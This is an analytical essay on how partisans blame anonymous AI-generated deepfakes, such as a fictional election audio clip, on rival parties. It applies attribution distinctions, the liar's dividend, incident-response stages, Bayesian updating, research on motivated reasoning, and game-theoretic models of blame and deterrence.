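# Partisan Blame for Anonymous AI-Generated Deception and Its Effect on Incident Response

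## What is in dispute when an anonymous fake appears

Software can now produce a convincing recording of a person saying words they never spoke, and anyone can post it anonymously. *Synthetic media* is images, audio or video that AI made or substantially altered. A *deepfake* is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. When an anonymous deepfake of a politician appears, people may name a culprit before anyone has evidence of one, and they often blame the *out-party*, the party they oppose. Others respond that the recording is genuine.

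Similar disputes could follow a *serious AI incident*, in which an AI system causes or nearly causes major harm through misuse, malfunction or an unintended action of its own. People would argue over the source while somebody still had to limit the damage. An election fake is a simpler case that already involves most of the important distinctions.

### One clip, four questions

Suppose that, three days before a vote for governor, an anonymous account with eleven followers posts a forty-second audio clip. In it, a voice like that of one candidate, Hale, tells a donor that she will close the state's rural hospitals once she wins. By evening, Hale's campaign is accusing her opponent, Brandt, of forging the clip. Brandt's campaign replies that the clip is genuine and that Hale is lying. A television commentator blames Russia. Hale and Brandt are fictional, but the scenario is not new. In *Deepfakes*,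 Chesney and Citron (2018) imagined a fake audio clip that appears to reveal a candidate's crimes on the eve of an election.

All three camps have drawn conclusions too soon. Between them, they are answering four questions at once: whether the clip is synthetic, what tool made it, who made and spread it, and who ordered or paid for it.

Whether the clip is synthetic is a question about the file. A *detector*, software that estimates whether a file is synthetic, may help answer it. So may a *provenance record*, signed data on how the file was made and edited, if the clip has one. Forensic tools have limits, but even a perfect detector would give Hale no grounds for accusing Brandt, because it would show only that the voice was machine-made, not who generated it.

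Which tool made the fake is a narrower question. Some generators put a *watermark*, a hidden signal, in their output so that others can recognise it later. If investigators traced Hale's clip to a commercial voice-cloning service, any of its customers could be a suspect, and the company's records might lead to an account. If the tool was one that anybody can download and run at home, there would be no customer records to request.

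The person who makes a clip and the person who spreads it may be different, and both can be hard to identify. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) points out that the data attached to a file may not identify whoever generated it, and that whoever posts it may hide their network address with software such as Tor. Most of the people who pass Hale's clip along will be ordinary voters who believe it. Researchers who study *influence operations*, which are coordinated and usually disguised efforts to shape opinion in a target population, constantly encounter this mixture of deceivers and sincere participants. *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) describes a Facebook group that an adversary set up to inspire a demonstration. Hundreds of real people with real grievances had signed up to take part.

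People may also dispute who ordered or paid for the clip. Pamment and Smith give the example of the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in St Petersburg that allegedly belonged to Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with reported ties to Vladimir Putin. It probably acted on the Russian state's behalf or on its instructions, but because the state did not own it, Putin could keep his distance. Even proof that a state paid does not settle whether it is legally responsible for conduct it outsourced. *State Outsourcing of Information Operations* (2025), an Opinio Juris post on international law, separates the rules that decide this from the gathering of technical evidence.

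Computer security has long made similar distinctions. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates *attribution* (establishing where something came from) to a machine, to the person at the keys and to the party ultimately responsible. Lin argues that which of these matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. With a suspected fake, people may also dispute whether anything was forged. Forensic evidence can usually show whether a cyber intrusion took place, but in Hale's case the two campaigns do not agree that anyone forged anything.

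Knowing who spread the clip also doesn't establish whether it is fake. Intelligence agencies might prove that a foreign government spread it, and Hale might still have said every word of it. Chesney and Citron describe an adversary that steals genuine documents and releases them mixed with forgeries, so a hostile source is poor evidence that any particular item is false.

Investigators with plenty of time and money often cannot establish who is responsible for a deception. Specialist staff at the European Union's foreign service, EEAS (2026), had a year to examine 540 incidents from 2025 that they had judged to be foreign information manipulation, 27% of which involved AI. They attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. They left the other 65% unattributed, although they saw signs that these were coordinated with Russian or Chinese networks. The figures do not show how many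 fakes are domestic, because the service looks for foreign manipulation, and only in a selection of regions and languages.

Hale's voters have three days and much less evidence. Pamment and Smith sort the evidence by who holds it. Platforms have the technical traces, governments have secret intelligence, and journalists and researchers mostly have what is public. Of the 59 research reports on influence operations they reviewed, 19 made their own attribution, 26 repeated someone else's, 10 added evidence to an attribution made elsewhere, and 4 made none. Several reports that name the same culprit may therefore be repeating a single finding.

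The public is left with the content of the clip and the question of who benefits. Pamment and Smith treat that question as a useful exercise, but they warn that an operator can design a campaign to look like someone else's. Brandt stands to gain from the clip, but so does any supporter with a laptop or any foreign state that prefers him. If the forgery is clumsy enough to embarrass Brandt, Hale's side gains too. A guess from motive can be reasonable but still fall far short of attribution. Pamment and Smith reserve that term for a methodical process of collecting and assessing evidence, and they note that blame requires no evidence.

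### The ways of naming the wrong source

*Misattribution* means naming the wrong source, and Hale's clip leaves room for several versions of it.

If the clip is a forgery and Brandt had nothing to do with it, blaming him takes votes from an innocent candidate and eases the pressure on the real forger, who may have planned for that. Hale's campaign could be right that the clip is fake but wrong that Brandt was responsible, and listeners who learn that it was right about the forgery may well believe its accusation too.

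If a local consultant made the clip, the commentator would be wrong to blame Russia. The accusation would let people avoid accusing someone local, and it would send investigators to the wrong country. The clip could also have both foreign and domestic sources. The Government of Canada's *Cabinet Directive on the Critical Election Incident Public Protocol*, which sets out how officials warn the public about interference during a campaign, allows for foreign actors who work with or through domestic ones.

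Now suppose that Hale did say it. Calling the recording fake is also misattribution, because it attributes her own words to a machine. It tends to lead to a second error, because people who believe the recording is forged will look for a forger, and Brandt is the obvious suspect.

The remaining error is to accept a fake as genuine, which credits Hale with words she never spoke. Chesney and Citron open their article with a 2018 case of this kind. Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, had appeared in a video tearing up a shooting target. Someone altered a still image so that she seemed to be tearing up the United States Constitution, and many people believed it. They say the harm was limited because the genuine image was already in wide circulation, journalists were paying close attention, and the fakes were poor. A fake audio clip of a private conversation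 lacks the first of these protections because there is no original to compare it with, and Hale cannot easily prove that a conversation did not happen.

### The liar's dividend

The *liar's dividend* is the benefit a person gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake, because the public knows that fakes exist. Chesney and Citron introduced the term in *Deep Fakes*, which they posted as a draft in July 2018 and published in the *California Law Review* in 2019. They had already described the idea in a shorter piece in February 2018, writing that awareness of deepfakes might supply "a ready excuse to disregard unwelcome evidence".

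Chesney and Citron describe two ways a person might falsely deny an accusation. The person could produce a doctored recording that seems to contradict it, but an expert could expose the forgery. Or the person could call a genuine recording a deepfake, which takes no technical skill and leaves no forged file to examine. They argue that this second method works better the more the public knows about deepfakes, so the "liar's dividend" grows "in proportion to success in educating the public". If they are right, a government that runs a good campaign of warnings about synthetic media would also make it easier for the accused to lie.

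Chesney and Citron based that prediction on known cognitive biases, such as people's readiness to accept information that pleases them. They did not measure how much a false denial helps the person who makes it. Researchers later studied that question in experiments.

### What responders do, and in what order

While the campaigns trade accusations, somebody has to decide what to do about the clip, and computer security again has the most usable vocabulary for describing that work. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups the work into detection, response and recovery, with preparation going on all the time. For an anonymous fake, it helps to divide the work into six stages: detect, contain, inform, attribute, act against the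 culprit, and prevent a repeat.

Detecting Hale's clip means noticing it and judging it serious enough to need a response. Containment, in the NIST guide, means preventing an incident from expanding. For a clip, that might mean platforms stop recommending it or close the accounts that are pushing it. Informing means telling the public, the campaigns and the press what officials know. Attribution comes next, followed by any resulting punishment or retaliation, and then by repairs that make the same trick harder to repeat. The stages overlap in practice. Nelson and colleagues want teams to share lessons as soon as they find them, because recovery from an attack now often takes weeks or months.

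Attribution comes after containment in incident response. In a draft of its 2012 guidance, quoted in Route Fifty's *New, stealthy threats change best responses to cyberattack* (2012), NIST warned that identifying even the attacking computer can be "a time-consuming and futile process" that distracts a team from limiting the harm. The 2025 guide that replaced the 2012 guidance keeps the same order of priorities. In it, Nelson and colleagues tell responders to *determine* the sequence of events, but only to *attempt* to determine which threat actors were involved.

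The attacker's identity still matters in the first hours. Nelson and colleagues suggest characterisation of the threat actor as one factor in deciding which incidents to handle first, so a team with a wrong idea of its attacker can misjudge the urgency from the start. They also describe responders who let an intruder continue inside a controlled environment to gather evidence, and they call the resulting delay in containment potentially dangerous.

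The analogy with computers has a limit. Taking an infected machine off the network stops the harm it was doing, but removing every copy of Hale's clip does not help voters who have already heard it. Informing people therefore matters more in the response to a fake.

### Which measures need a name

The public argument tends to be about measures that cannot proceed until someone identifies a culprit. A defamation suit needs a defendant. Chesney and Citron list attribution as the first obstacle to civil claims over deepfakes, followed by the problem that an identified forger may live beyond the reach of American courts. Prosecutors have better means of investigation than private plaintiffs, but they too must charge somebody. Governments use attributions to support sanctions and the expulsion of diplomats, as Pamment and Smith note, and these measures require more than identifying the person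 who carried out the deception. Under Lin's distinction, a platform that wants to close an account needs to identify only the account, the police need to identify a person, and a foreign ministry needs to identify the sponsor.

Other measures can go ahead while the culprit is unknown, and platforms regularly take them. Pamment and Smith drew on a database of 520 results for takedowns by Facebook, Google, YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, and found that about two-thirds clearly named an actor. The rest had no clear public attribution, though some of the companies may have had private suspicions. A platform can act because a network of fake accounts breaks its rules, whoever runs the network. Chesney and Citron proposed a legal remedy that also doesn't depend on identifying the forger, under which American platforms would keep their immunity for what users post only if they took reasonable steps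 against illegal uses of their services.

Preventing a repeat falls between the two groups. It depends heavily on how the forger did it, and investigators can often learn that without learning who did it. Palmertz (2025), in *Attribution of Information Influence Operations*, counts the "how" and the "why" as parts of attribution alongside the "who". EEAS analysts group incidents by shared tools and habits, presuming that one actor is behind each group even where they cannot say which. Still, an unnamed forger is free to try again, which is the best argument for doing the slow work of attribution once the emergency has passed.

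Canada's rules allow officials to warn the public about an election incident without identifying who is responsible. Under a Cabinet directive, a panel of five senior civil servants decides by consensus whether to alert the country during a campaign. The directive states that attribution may be "not possible within the timelines permitted by events" and bases the decision on the incident's impact on a free and fair election. An announcement describes the incident, what officials know and consider appropriate to disclose, and any steps citizens should take to protect themselves.

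Such a warning can still draw officials into the dispute. In Hale's case, officials could tell voters on the second day that an anonymous account had posted the clip and that nobody had authenticated it. To call it fake, they would have to determine whether it was synthetic, and the answer would help one candidate just before the vote. The Canadian panel must weigh how much confidence officials have in their information, and before any announcement it gives the Prime Minister and the other major party leaders the same briefing. It is harder to say how voters would react to a warning that named nobody. The Privy Council Office's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election* (2025) records weekly press briefings throughout the campaign and no incident that threatened a free and fair vote.

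## Models of how rival camps reach different culprits from the same evidence

Campaign staff may accuse the other side just because doing so helps their campaign. Voters who gain nothing by lying also disagree about the culprit, and they can do so even when each reasons correctly from what they already believe. The standard way to show this is with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief using new evidence.

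### One forensic finding, two verdicts

In words, an explanation gains ground to the extent that it predicted the evidence better than its rivals did. In symbols, if E is the evidence and the suspects are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the probability that suspect i is responsible is

P(i | E) = P(E | i) × P(i) ÷ [P(E | 1) × P(1) + P(E | 2) × P(2) + P(E | 3) × P(3) + …]

P(i) is the *prior*, how likely a person thinks suspect i is to be responsible before seeing the evidence. P(E | i) is the probability of that evidence if suspect i did it. The left side is the *posterior*, the person's revised belief. The sum at the end covers every way the evidence could have come about, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one. When a person compares just two suspects, the evidence matters only through its *likelihood ratio*, how many times more probable it is if one suspect did it than if the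 other did.

Ruth, a fictional voter who supports Hale, is sure that the clip is a forgery. Before anyone investigates, she assigns a probability of 0.7 to Brandt's side having made it, 0.2 to a foreign state, and 0.1 to someone on Hale's own side who wanted Brandt to look like a forger. These numbers are invented, and only surveys can measure how lopsided real voters' suspicions are. A forensic agency then announces that a foreign state made the clip. Ruth thinks an honest agency would name a foreign state with probability 0.8 if a foreign state made it and 0.1 if somebody else did.

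Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.07 for Brandt's side, 0.16 for a foreign state and 0.01 for Hale's side, which add up to 0.24. Dividing each by 0.24 gives posterior probabilities of 29%, 67% and 4%. Ruth started out blaming Brandt, but after one credible report she considers a foreign state the most likely culprit.

Now suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that the agency would name a foreign state regardless of the truth, perhaps because its director owes his job to Brandt's party and wants the matter closed. The announcement would then have a probability of 0.9 if a foreign state was responsible (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 0.55 if it was not (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1). The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 1.6, so Ruth still blames Brandt after the announcement.

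| Suspect | Before the announcement | After it, if Ruth trusts the agency | After it, if she sees a 50% chance of a fixed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt's side | 70% | 29% | 62% |
| A foreign state | 20% | 67% | 29% |
| Hale's own side | 10% | 4% | 9% |

With these priors, Brandt returns to first place once Ruth sees slightly more than a 15% chance that the verdict was fixed. The announcement also hurts the agency more than the table suggests, because it is evidence about the agency's honesty. A fixed agency was certain to name a foreign state, while an honest one, given Ruth's priors, had only a 24% chance of doing so. Following the rule exactly, Ruth lowers her belief that the agency is honest from 50% to 19% because it told her something she did not expect.

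If the agency investigated again and still named a foreign state, Ruth would keep 62% on Brandt's side, because she would expect a rigged agency to repeat its finding. If a second body that she trusted, with the same error rates, investigated independently and also named a foreign state, she would put 77% on a foreign state. A report from that body that only repeated the agency's finding would give her no new evidence.

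Carl, who supports Brandt, may start with Ruth's probabilities reversed, 0.7 on Hale's side and 0.1 on Brandt's. If both trust the agency, both end at 67% for a foreign state and mostly agree. If both think the announcement may be rigged, each ends with 62% on the other's party, even though they read the same announcement and reasoned from it in the same way.

### Doubt about whether anyone forged the clip

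Ruth never considered that the clip might be real. Most listeners would have to decide whether it was before looking for a forger, and the same rule applies to that decision. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) use it in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* to quantify the liar's dividend.

They imagine a voter who comes across a political recording that has no provenance record and that a detector has let through as genuine. Four quantities determine how far she should believe it. The share of political recordings in circulation that are synthetic is π. The detector's sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags a synthetic recording, and its false-positive rate, f, is the probability that it flags a genuine one. The share of genuine recordings that carry a signed provenance record is c. Then

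P(genuine | unsigned and passed) = (1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) ÷ [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

The numerator counts genuine recordings that nobody signed and the detector passed, and the denominator adds the fakes that the detector missed. Darapaneni and colleagues define the liar's dividend as one minus this probability, which is the doubt that a politician caught on a genuine recording can exploit.

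If no recordings are signed, and a detector catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings, a recording that passes the detector is 97% likely to be genuine when one recording in ten is synthetic and 88% likely when three in ten are. A detector that catches 90% of fakes raises the second figure to 96%. But if 90% of genuine recordings are signed and three recordings in ten are synthetic, an unsigned recording that passes the better detector is only 69% likely to be genuine, because a real recording would probably have been signed. Darapaneni and colleagues welcome this effect because they expect campaigns to sign whatever they want people to believe, leaving unsigned only the recordings that nobody vouches for.

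That argument applies better to a rally than to Hale's clip. A campaign films its own rallies and can sign the footage, but a guest who secretly records a candidate talking to a donor has good reason to leave no signature. For such recordings c may be close to zero, even if the average across all recordings is 90%. A voter who applies the average would give the clip a 69% chance of being genuine when she should give it 96%. The error would be largest for leaked recordings, which are the ones politicians most want to deny. Channels also strip signatures, and Darapaneni and colleagues note that WhatsApp does so by default, so c should be the share of genuine recordings that are still signed when somebody plays them.

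Darapaneni and colleagues also assume that nobody can forge a signature, so they set the dividend on signed recordings at zero. *How Relevant is the Turing Test in the Age of Sophisbots?* (2019) describes a simple way around this, which is to play the fake on a screen and film it with an approved camera, which then signs the result. If three in ten recordings are synthetic and one in twenty fakes gets signed this way, a signed recording is 82% likely to be genuine when a tenth of genuine recordings carry signatures, and 98% likely when nine-tenths do. Wide adoption therefore makes signed recordings more trustworthy, which the formula doesn't account for, and in the early years a signature deserves less trust than Darapaneni and colleagues give it.

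The sensitivity s also changes over time, as they acknowledge. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) reports that detector accuracy fell from 99.5% to 76% across four years of image generators. If a detector caught nothing, three in ten recordings were synthetic and nobody signed theirs, the voter would give an unsigned recording a 69% chance of being real, about the same as with no test.

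The most doubtful assumption is that π is a single fact about the world. A voter's judgment depends on the share of recordings she believes to be synthetic, and that share may differ between kinds of recordings. If Ruth thinks 60% of the clips that embarrass Hale are fakes, and Carl thinks 10% are, then after such a clip passes the weaker detector, Ruth is 68% confident that it is real and Carl is 97% confident. Public warnings can raise π for everyone even if the number of fakes stays the same, which was Chesney and Citron's worry about educating the public.

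The formula leaves out the politician's denial, so the doubt is the same whether the politician speaks up or keeps quiet. Adding the denial shows when lying works. If everyone embarrassed by a recording calls it fake, whether it is or not, the claim carries no information. But if victims of real forgeries always deny and guilty speakers deny only half the time, a denial doubles the odds of forgery, and a recording's chance of being fake rises from 12% to 21%. The liar benefits because honest victims make the same claim, and the benefit shrinks as more liars make it. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as an extension of a defence lawyers already know, called "Some Other Dude Did It" in digital forensics.

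Darapaneni and colleagues raise two objections to their own formula. First, campaigns and platforms choose how much synthetic material circulates, so π changes with policy. Second, voters may not update their beliefs. Citing earlier research on fake news, the researchers suggest that voters mostly do not, and that the main harm may be that synthetic media gives people an excuse to disbelieve what is real. If so, the formula describes how much doubt would be reasonable, and actual doubt could be well above or below that level.

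### Bias or different starting points

An obvious objection is that Ruth dismisses the agency's answer because she dislikes it, not because she distrusts the agency. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*, in which the wish to reach a conclusion changes how a person handles the evidence.

Suppose a second Hale supporter, Dana, completely trusted the agency until it cleared Brandt, and then decided it must be crooked. Dana could end up with exactly Ruth's numbers, 62%, 29% and 9%. A pollster who asked both women whom they blamed would see no difference between them. Asking how fair the investigation was would not help, since both would call it unfair.

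Reversing the finding does not distinguish Dana from Ruth, because both would have welcomed a report blaming Brandt. Ruth suspects that the agency is rigged only in Brandt's favour, so a report against him could come only from honest investigators, and it would raise her probability that his side was responsible from 70% to 95%. She accepts a finding that suits her and discounts one that does not, and both reactions follow from her prior beliefs. If she follows the rule, however, she cannot become more suspicious of Brandt under every possible finding. Her probability for Brandt's side would be 62% if the agency named a foreign state, 95% if it named Brandt and 41% if it named Hale's side. Weighted by how likely she thought each finding was, these average to the 70% she started with. A voter whose suspicion of Brandt would have grown under every possible finding is biased, but researchers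 seldom see how a voter responds to more than one finding.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, find a problem in the two most common experimental designs for studying such reasoning. In one, researchers describe identical methods but switch the conclusion so that it pleases or annoys the participant's party. In the other, they attribute identical information to a friendly or a hostile party. Both switches change the information's political appeal along with other things that affect reasoning, so even with random assignment, a difference between the groups does not show that political motivation caused it. An experiment that told half its participants that investigators had traced a fake to Democrats, and the other half that they had traced it to Republicans, would have the same problem.

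In a companion paper, *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) explain that people's political identities are correlated with the news they have seen and their specific beliefs about the issue. A conclusion unfavorable to a person's party therefore usually also contradicts what that person already believed. People are more critical of evidence that contradicts their beliefs, even on nonpolitical subjects.

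Instead, they gave people evidence of known reliability. In the first of two studies, they asked about 500 Americans, recruited online, to judge 16 political statements on a scale from certainly false to certainly true. Half the statements flattered Democrats and half Republicans. After each judgment, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was right two times in three. They then judged every statement again. From each person's first judgment and the reliability of the signal, the researchers could calculate what that person should have concluded. Someone who was 70% sure a statement was true and then saw FALSE should have dropped to 54%.

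The researchers tested a popular theory that clever partisans are the most biased because they are better at arguing away what they dislike. They found little sign of this, and people who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the correct answer. The study is less useful for understanding blame, because a message that says only TRUE, with a known error rate, leaves no room for Ruth's doubt about how far to trust the agency.

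Tappin and colleagues note that people can criticize evidence and still be persuaded by it, which matters when interpreting surveys. In a 1987 experiment they describe, women who drank a lot of coffee judged research linking coffee to a disease harshly, but still substantially raised their estimate of their own risk. Similarly, a partisan who dismisses an attribution report may be more persuaded by it than she admits.

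Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found a way to use realistic political information without having to know how strong it is. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which a person learns two things should not affect her final belief. If party loyalty distorts how people read arguments, it should distort more when they learn the party line first. So the researchers gave participants real arguments about American ballot propositions and examples of who supported and opposed each one, and varied the partisan mix of the supporters and the order in which participants saw the arguments and the examples.

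Participants behaved much as the older literature predicts. They found congenial arguments more persuasive, and an endorsement from their own party moved them more than twice as much as a good argument did. But the order made no difference. Little and Nunnari point out that all of this is what one would expect from people who sincerely think their party tends to back better policies.

They then ran a second study in which participants argued for or against a proposition, on a side assigned at random. This time the order mattered. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists, who argue for a living, may be more prone to motivated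 reasoning than ordinary voters. If so, Hale's press office would be a worse judge of the clip than Ruth, even if it had no wish to deceive.

Little and Nunnari review an experiment that provides evidence on the other side. People guess a number and then hear from a source that the truth is higher or lower than their guess. Since each person thought the two equally likely, the claim should not affect how reliable they think the source is. People nevertheless tend to trust sources that tell them what they would like to hear, which is close to what Dana did with the agency.

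Loyalty can also bias judgment when the groups do not differ in prior knowledge, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* reports. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) gave more than 600 Americans a bogus personality test and assigned them at random to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, so team membership could not reflect what participants had read or whom they knew. The participants then judged statements, including one about which country had won more Nobel prizes. They more readily accepted claims that flattered their team and rejected unwelcome ones. This is the clearest evidence for motivation, but also the furthest from real blame, because people who have no idea how many Nobel prizes Greece has won lose nothing by guessing for their side.

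Motivated reasoning exists, but its share of partisan blame is unknown. None of these experiments asked participants to say who had made a fake, and the usual signs of bias do not settle the question. *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022) formally models voters who want to believe certain things. This motive leads voters with different preferences to hold different beliefs, and it makes their beliefs respond less to what actually happens. Ruth and Carl show both effects, although their calculations include no motive.

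The distinction still has practical consequences. If Ruth's distrust is sincere, a second investigation by people she respects would change her mind, whereas Dana would find something wrong with those people too.

### How sure is sure enough to act

A belief about the culprit does not yet tell anyone what to do. Let p be the probability that a suspect is guilty, W the cost of punishing the wrong party and D the cost of sparing the right one. Punishing the suspect carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, because the suspect may be innocent. Holding back carries an expected cost of p × D, because the suspect may be guilty. Punishing is better when p × D is larger than (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to

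p > W ÷ (W + D)

If punishing an innocent party is four times as bad as letting a guilty one go, then W is 4, D is 1 and the threshold is 0.8. Ruth's 67% belief that a foreign state was responsible falls below it, even in the version where she trusts the agency completely. Punishing on that belief has an expected loss of 1.33, compared with 0.67 for waiting. A second independent finding with the same error rates would raise her belief to 94%, above the threshold.

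Each response has its own threshold for how likely guilt must be, so the same belief can justify one response and rule out another. If temporarily restricting the account that posted the clip would do 1 unit of harm when the account is innocent, and wrongly leaving it alone would do 4, then restricting it is justified when the probability of guilt is above 0.2. Expelling a country's diplomats would have a higher threshold.

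*Abductive Corroboration* makes a related criticism of how developers score detectors. An accuracy figure usually gives equal weight to missing a fake and flagging a real recording, though the harm from the two mistakes can be very unequal. Whoever uses a detector's output to make a decision has to choose how much weight to give each mistake.

Doubt about the forgery also lowers p. Someone who is 75% sure the clip is fake, and 67% sure that a foreign state made it if it is fake, is only 50% sure that a foreign state forged it. Campaigns tend to skip this multiplication. Only Hale's staff know whether she said the words.

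People who agree on the odds can also disagree about punishment, because they weigh the two possible mistakes differently. If Ruth thinks that wrongly punishing Brandt would be no worse than letting him off, her threshold is 0.5, and the 62% she reached by distrusting the agency is enough to convict him. The threshold for a public accusation may be lower still for Hale's campaign, because a false accusation would mostly harm Brandt. An accuser for whom W is close to zero needs hardly any evidence, and no forensic report will deter it unless false accusations start to harm the accuser too.

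### When blaming costs something and silence does too

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) puts these costs into a game between two players. An attacker decides whether to strike, and a victim then decides whether to blame the attacker publicly. The attacker is vulnerable if the accusation would hurt it. It may be invulnerable because nobody can trace the attack convincingly or because the victim has no fitting way to retaliate. A knowledgeable victim knows which kind of attacker it faces, while any other victim has only a belief v that the attacker is vulnerable.

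Blaming a vulnerable attacker brings the victim a gain g. For a victim without knowledge, blaming an invulnerable attacker costs C, which covers the embarrassment of an accusation with nothing behind it and any reprisal. Saying nothing costs n, mostly in public anger at the inaction. The uninformed victim therefore expects v × g − (1 − v) × C from blaming and −n from silence, and should blame when

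v > (C − n) ÷ (g + C)

The article's conclusion prints this formula differently, but the version here follows from the payoffs. When silence carries no penalty, the formula reduces to the earlier threshold, with C in place of W and g in place of D. With C at 4 and g at 1, the victim needs 80% confidence to accuse. If public anger imposes a penalty of 1 for silence, the victim needs only 60%, so a belief of 67% now justifies an accusation on the same evidence. Edwards and colleagues interpret the American response to the 2016 theft of Democratic Party emails similarly. They describe public pressure mounting until the government named Russia, although President Obama doubted that shaming would work.

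The belief v in this model concerns whether blame will hurt the accused, not whether the accused is guilty. Guilt alone is a poor reason to accuse. When Israel bombed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, the Syrians probably knew who had done it, but Edwards and colleagues judge that their silence was reasonable because an accusation they could not back up would have made them look weak.

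The game has three possible outcomes: no attack, an attack that the victim tolerates, and an attack followed by blame. An attacker that blame cannot harm always attacks, however good the victim's forensics are, so Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim seldom benefits from improving its attribution alone. To deter an attacker that blame can harm, the victim has to reduce what the attacker gains or make blame more harmful. An anonymous forger running free software at home is close to an attacker that blame cannot harm, so better detectors are unlikely to discourage such forgers.

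Edwards and colleagues leave deliberate false accusations out of their game but consider honest mistakes. If a third party or an accident causes the harm and the victim blames the wrong player, the accused can make the same calculation and attack. Two players who had been at peace can end up fighting over something neither did. Hale and Brandt could end up in the same kind of fight after a stranger's forty-second clip.

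### Suspects who hide behind one another

Most disputes over a fake are about which of several suspects is responsible, so they need a model with more than two players. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model one defender and any number of potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike. Each attacker privately knows how much it would gain from striking, and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it.

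The defender sees a signal, which represents everything the defender knows about the event, from server locations to the style of the code. The signal can indicate an attack when there was none (a false alarm), show nothing when there was one (a detection failure), or point to the wrong attacker (misidentification). Retaliating against the guilty attacker brings the defender a benefit y, and retaliating against an innocent one brings y − 1, which is a loss because y is below 1. The defender therefore retaliates only if the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − y, which is 0.8 when y is 0.2. This is the same threshold as before, written in different terms.

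The defender calculates that probability with Bayes' rule, using the rates at which it expects each suspect to attack as its priors. In Ruth's case the priors came from outside the example, but here they depend on the suspects' own conduct, and the suspects know it. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any attack and suspects all the others less. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more too. Baliga and colleagues prove that the game still has only one equilibrium, meaning one set of strategies in which no player would want to change its own strategy alone.

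They see the mechanism in false-flag operations, in which an attacker poses as somebody else. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics from North Korean internet addresses, when North Korea was already suspected of other hacks. An extension of the model predicts that a mimic will copy suspects that are more aggressive, easier to detect, easier to identify or easier to imitate. An obvious culprit is therefore also the best party to frame. The analogy to Hale's clip is uncomfortable, because Ruth's 70% prior gives a third party a reason to forge something that looks like Brandt's work.

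One false alarm in the paper bears on Ruth's last suspect, "our own side." In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about what looked like a Russian attempt on its voter database. Hackers hired by the Michigan Democratic Party had simulated the attack. Nobody meant to frame Russia, but a voter who gave "our own side" no chance would have been wrong.

Baliga and colleagues show that better attribution does not necessarily deter attackers better. In their main example, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are possible attackers, and Iran must be 75% sure of a country's guilt to retaliate. At first, a third of attacks by either country go unnoticed. One signal points mostly to Israel and, in equilibrium, makes Iran 76% sure of Israel's guilt, just enough to retaliate. Another signal can come only from a Saudi attack. Israel attacks on four-fifths of its opportunities and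 Saudi Arabia on half.

Iran then improves its sensors and catches every Israeli attack, but the newly caught ones look Saudi. Because the "Saudi" signal is now less reliable, Iran stops retaliating on it, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. More of the attacks that look Israeli are then Saudi, so Iran's confidence in the "Israeli" signal falls to 67%, which is below the threshold for retaliating. Iran now detects more attacks but identifies the attackers less reliably, so in the new equilibrium it never retaliates. With no deterrence left, both countries attack whenever they can.

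A more precise signal can also lead to more attacks. Suppose the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it only some of the time. When it doesn't find the code, an attack from North Korean servers now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States retaliates less often. In the numerical example, North Korea's rate of attack rises from a quarter to a third. A watermark could have the same effect, by making the users of a marked generator look innocent whenever nobody finds the mark.

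Other improvements always help in this model, including reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks without adding to the confusion over who made them. Adding a harsher weapon to the defender's options strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because a defender unsure who attacked will use the milder weapon where it would once have used the severe one. Governments therefore risk weakening deterrence when they add gentler sanctions for cases of uncertain attribution. A public warning does not carry this risk as long as it accompanies punishment rather than replacing it.

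A defender does better if it can commit in advance, for example through a published military doctrine, and every attacker then strikes less often. However, the best doctrine is not tougher in every case, and it may call for less retaliation after especially ambiguous signals. The defender should direct its extra threats at suspects that respond to threats and whose attacks are easy to trace, and these may not be the most hostile.

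In Baliga and colleagues' model, the defender has no party and gains nothing by hitting the innocent, an assumption they build in by keeping y below 1. That assumption may be false for a government whose suspects include its domestic opponents. If punishing the opposition is worth more to the government than the cost of being wrong, y is above 1 and the threshold for punishing it falls below zero, so the government punishes the opposition whatever the evidence.

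Partisan blame also weakens deterrence, because an attacker in the model weighs the extra risk of punishment that an attack would bring. A party that officials blame for every fake, whoever made it, faces less extra risk if it makes one itself, and a forger whom nobody suspects faces none.

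## Surveys and experiments on whom people blame

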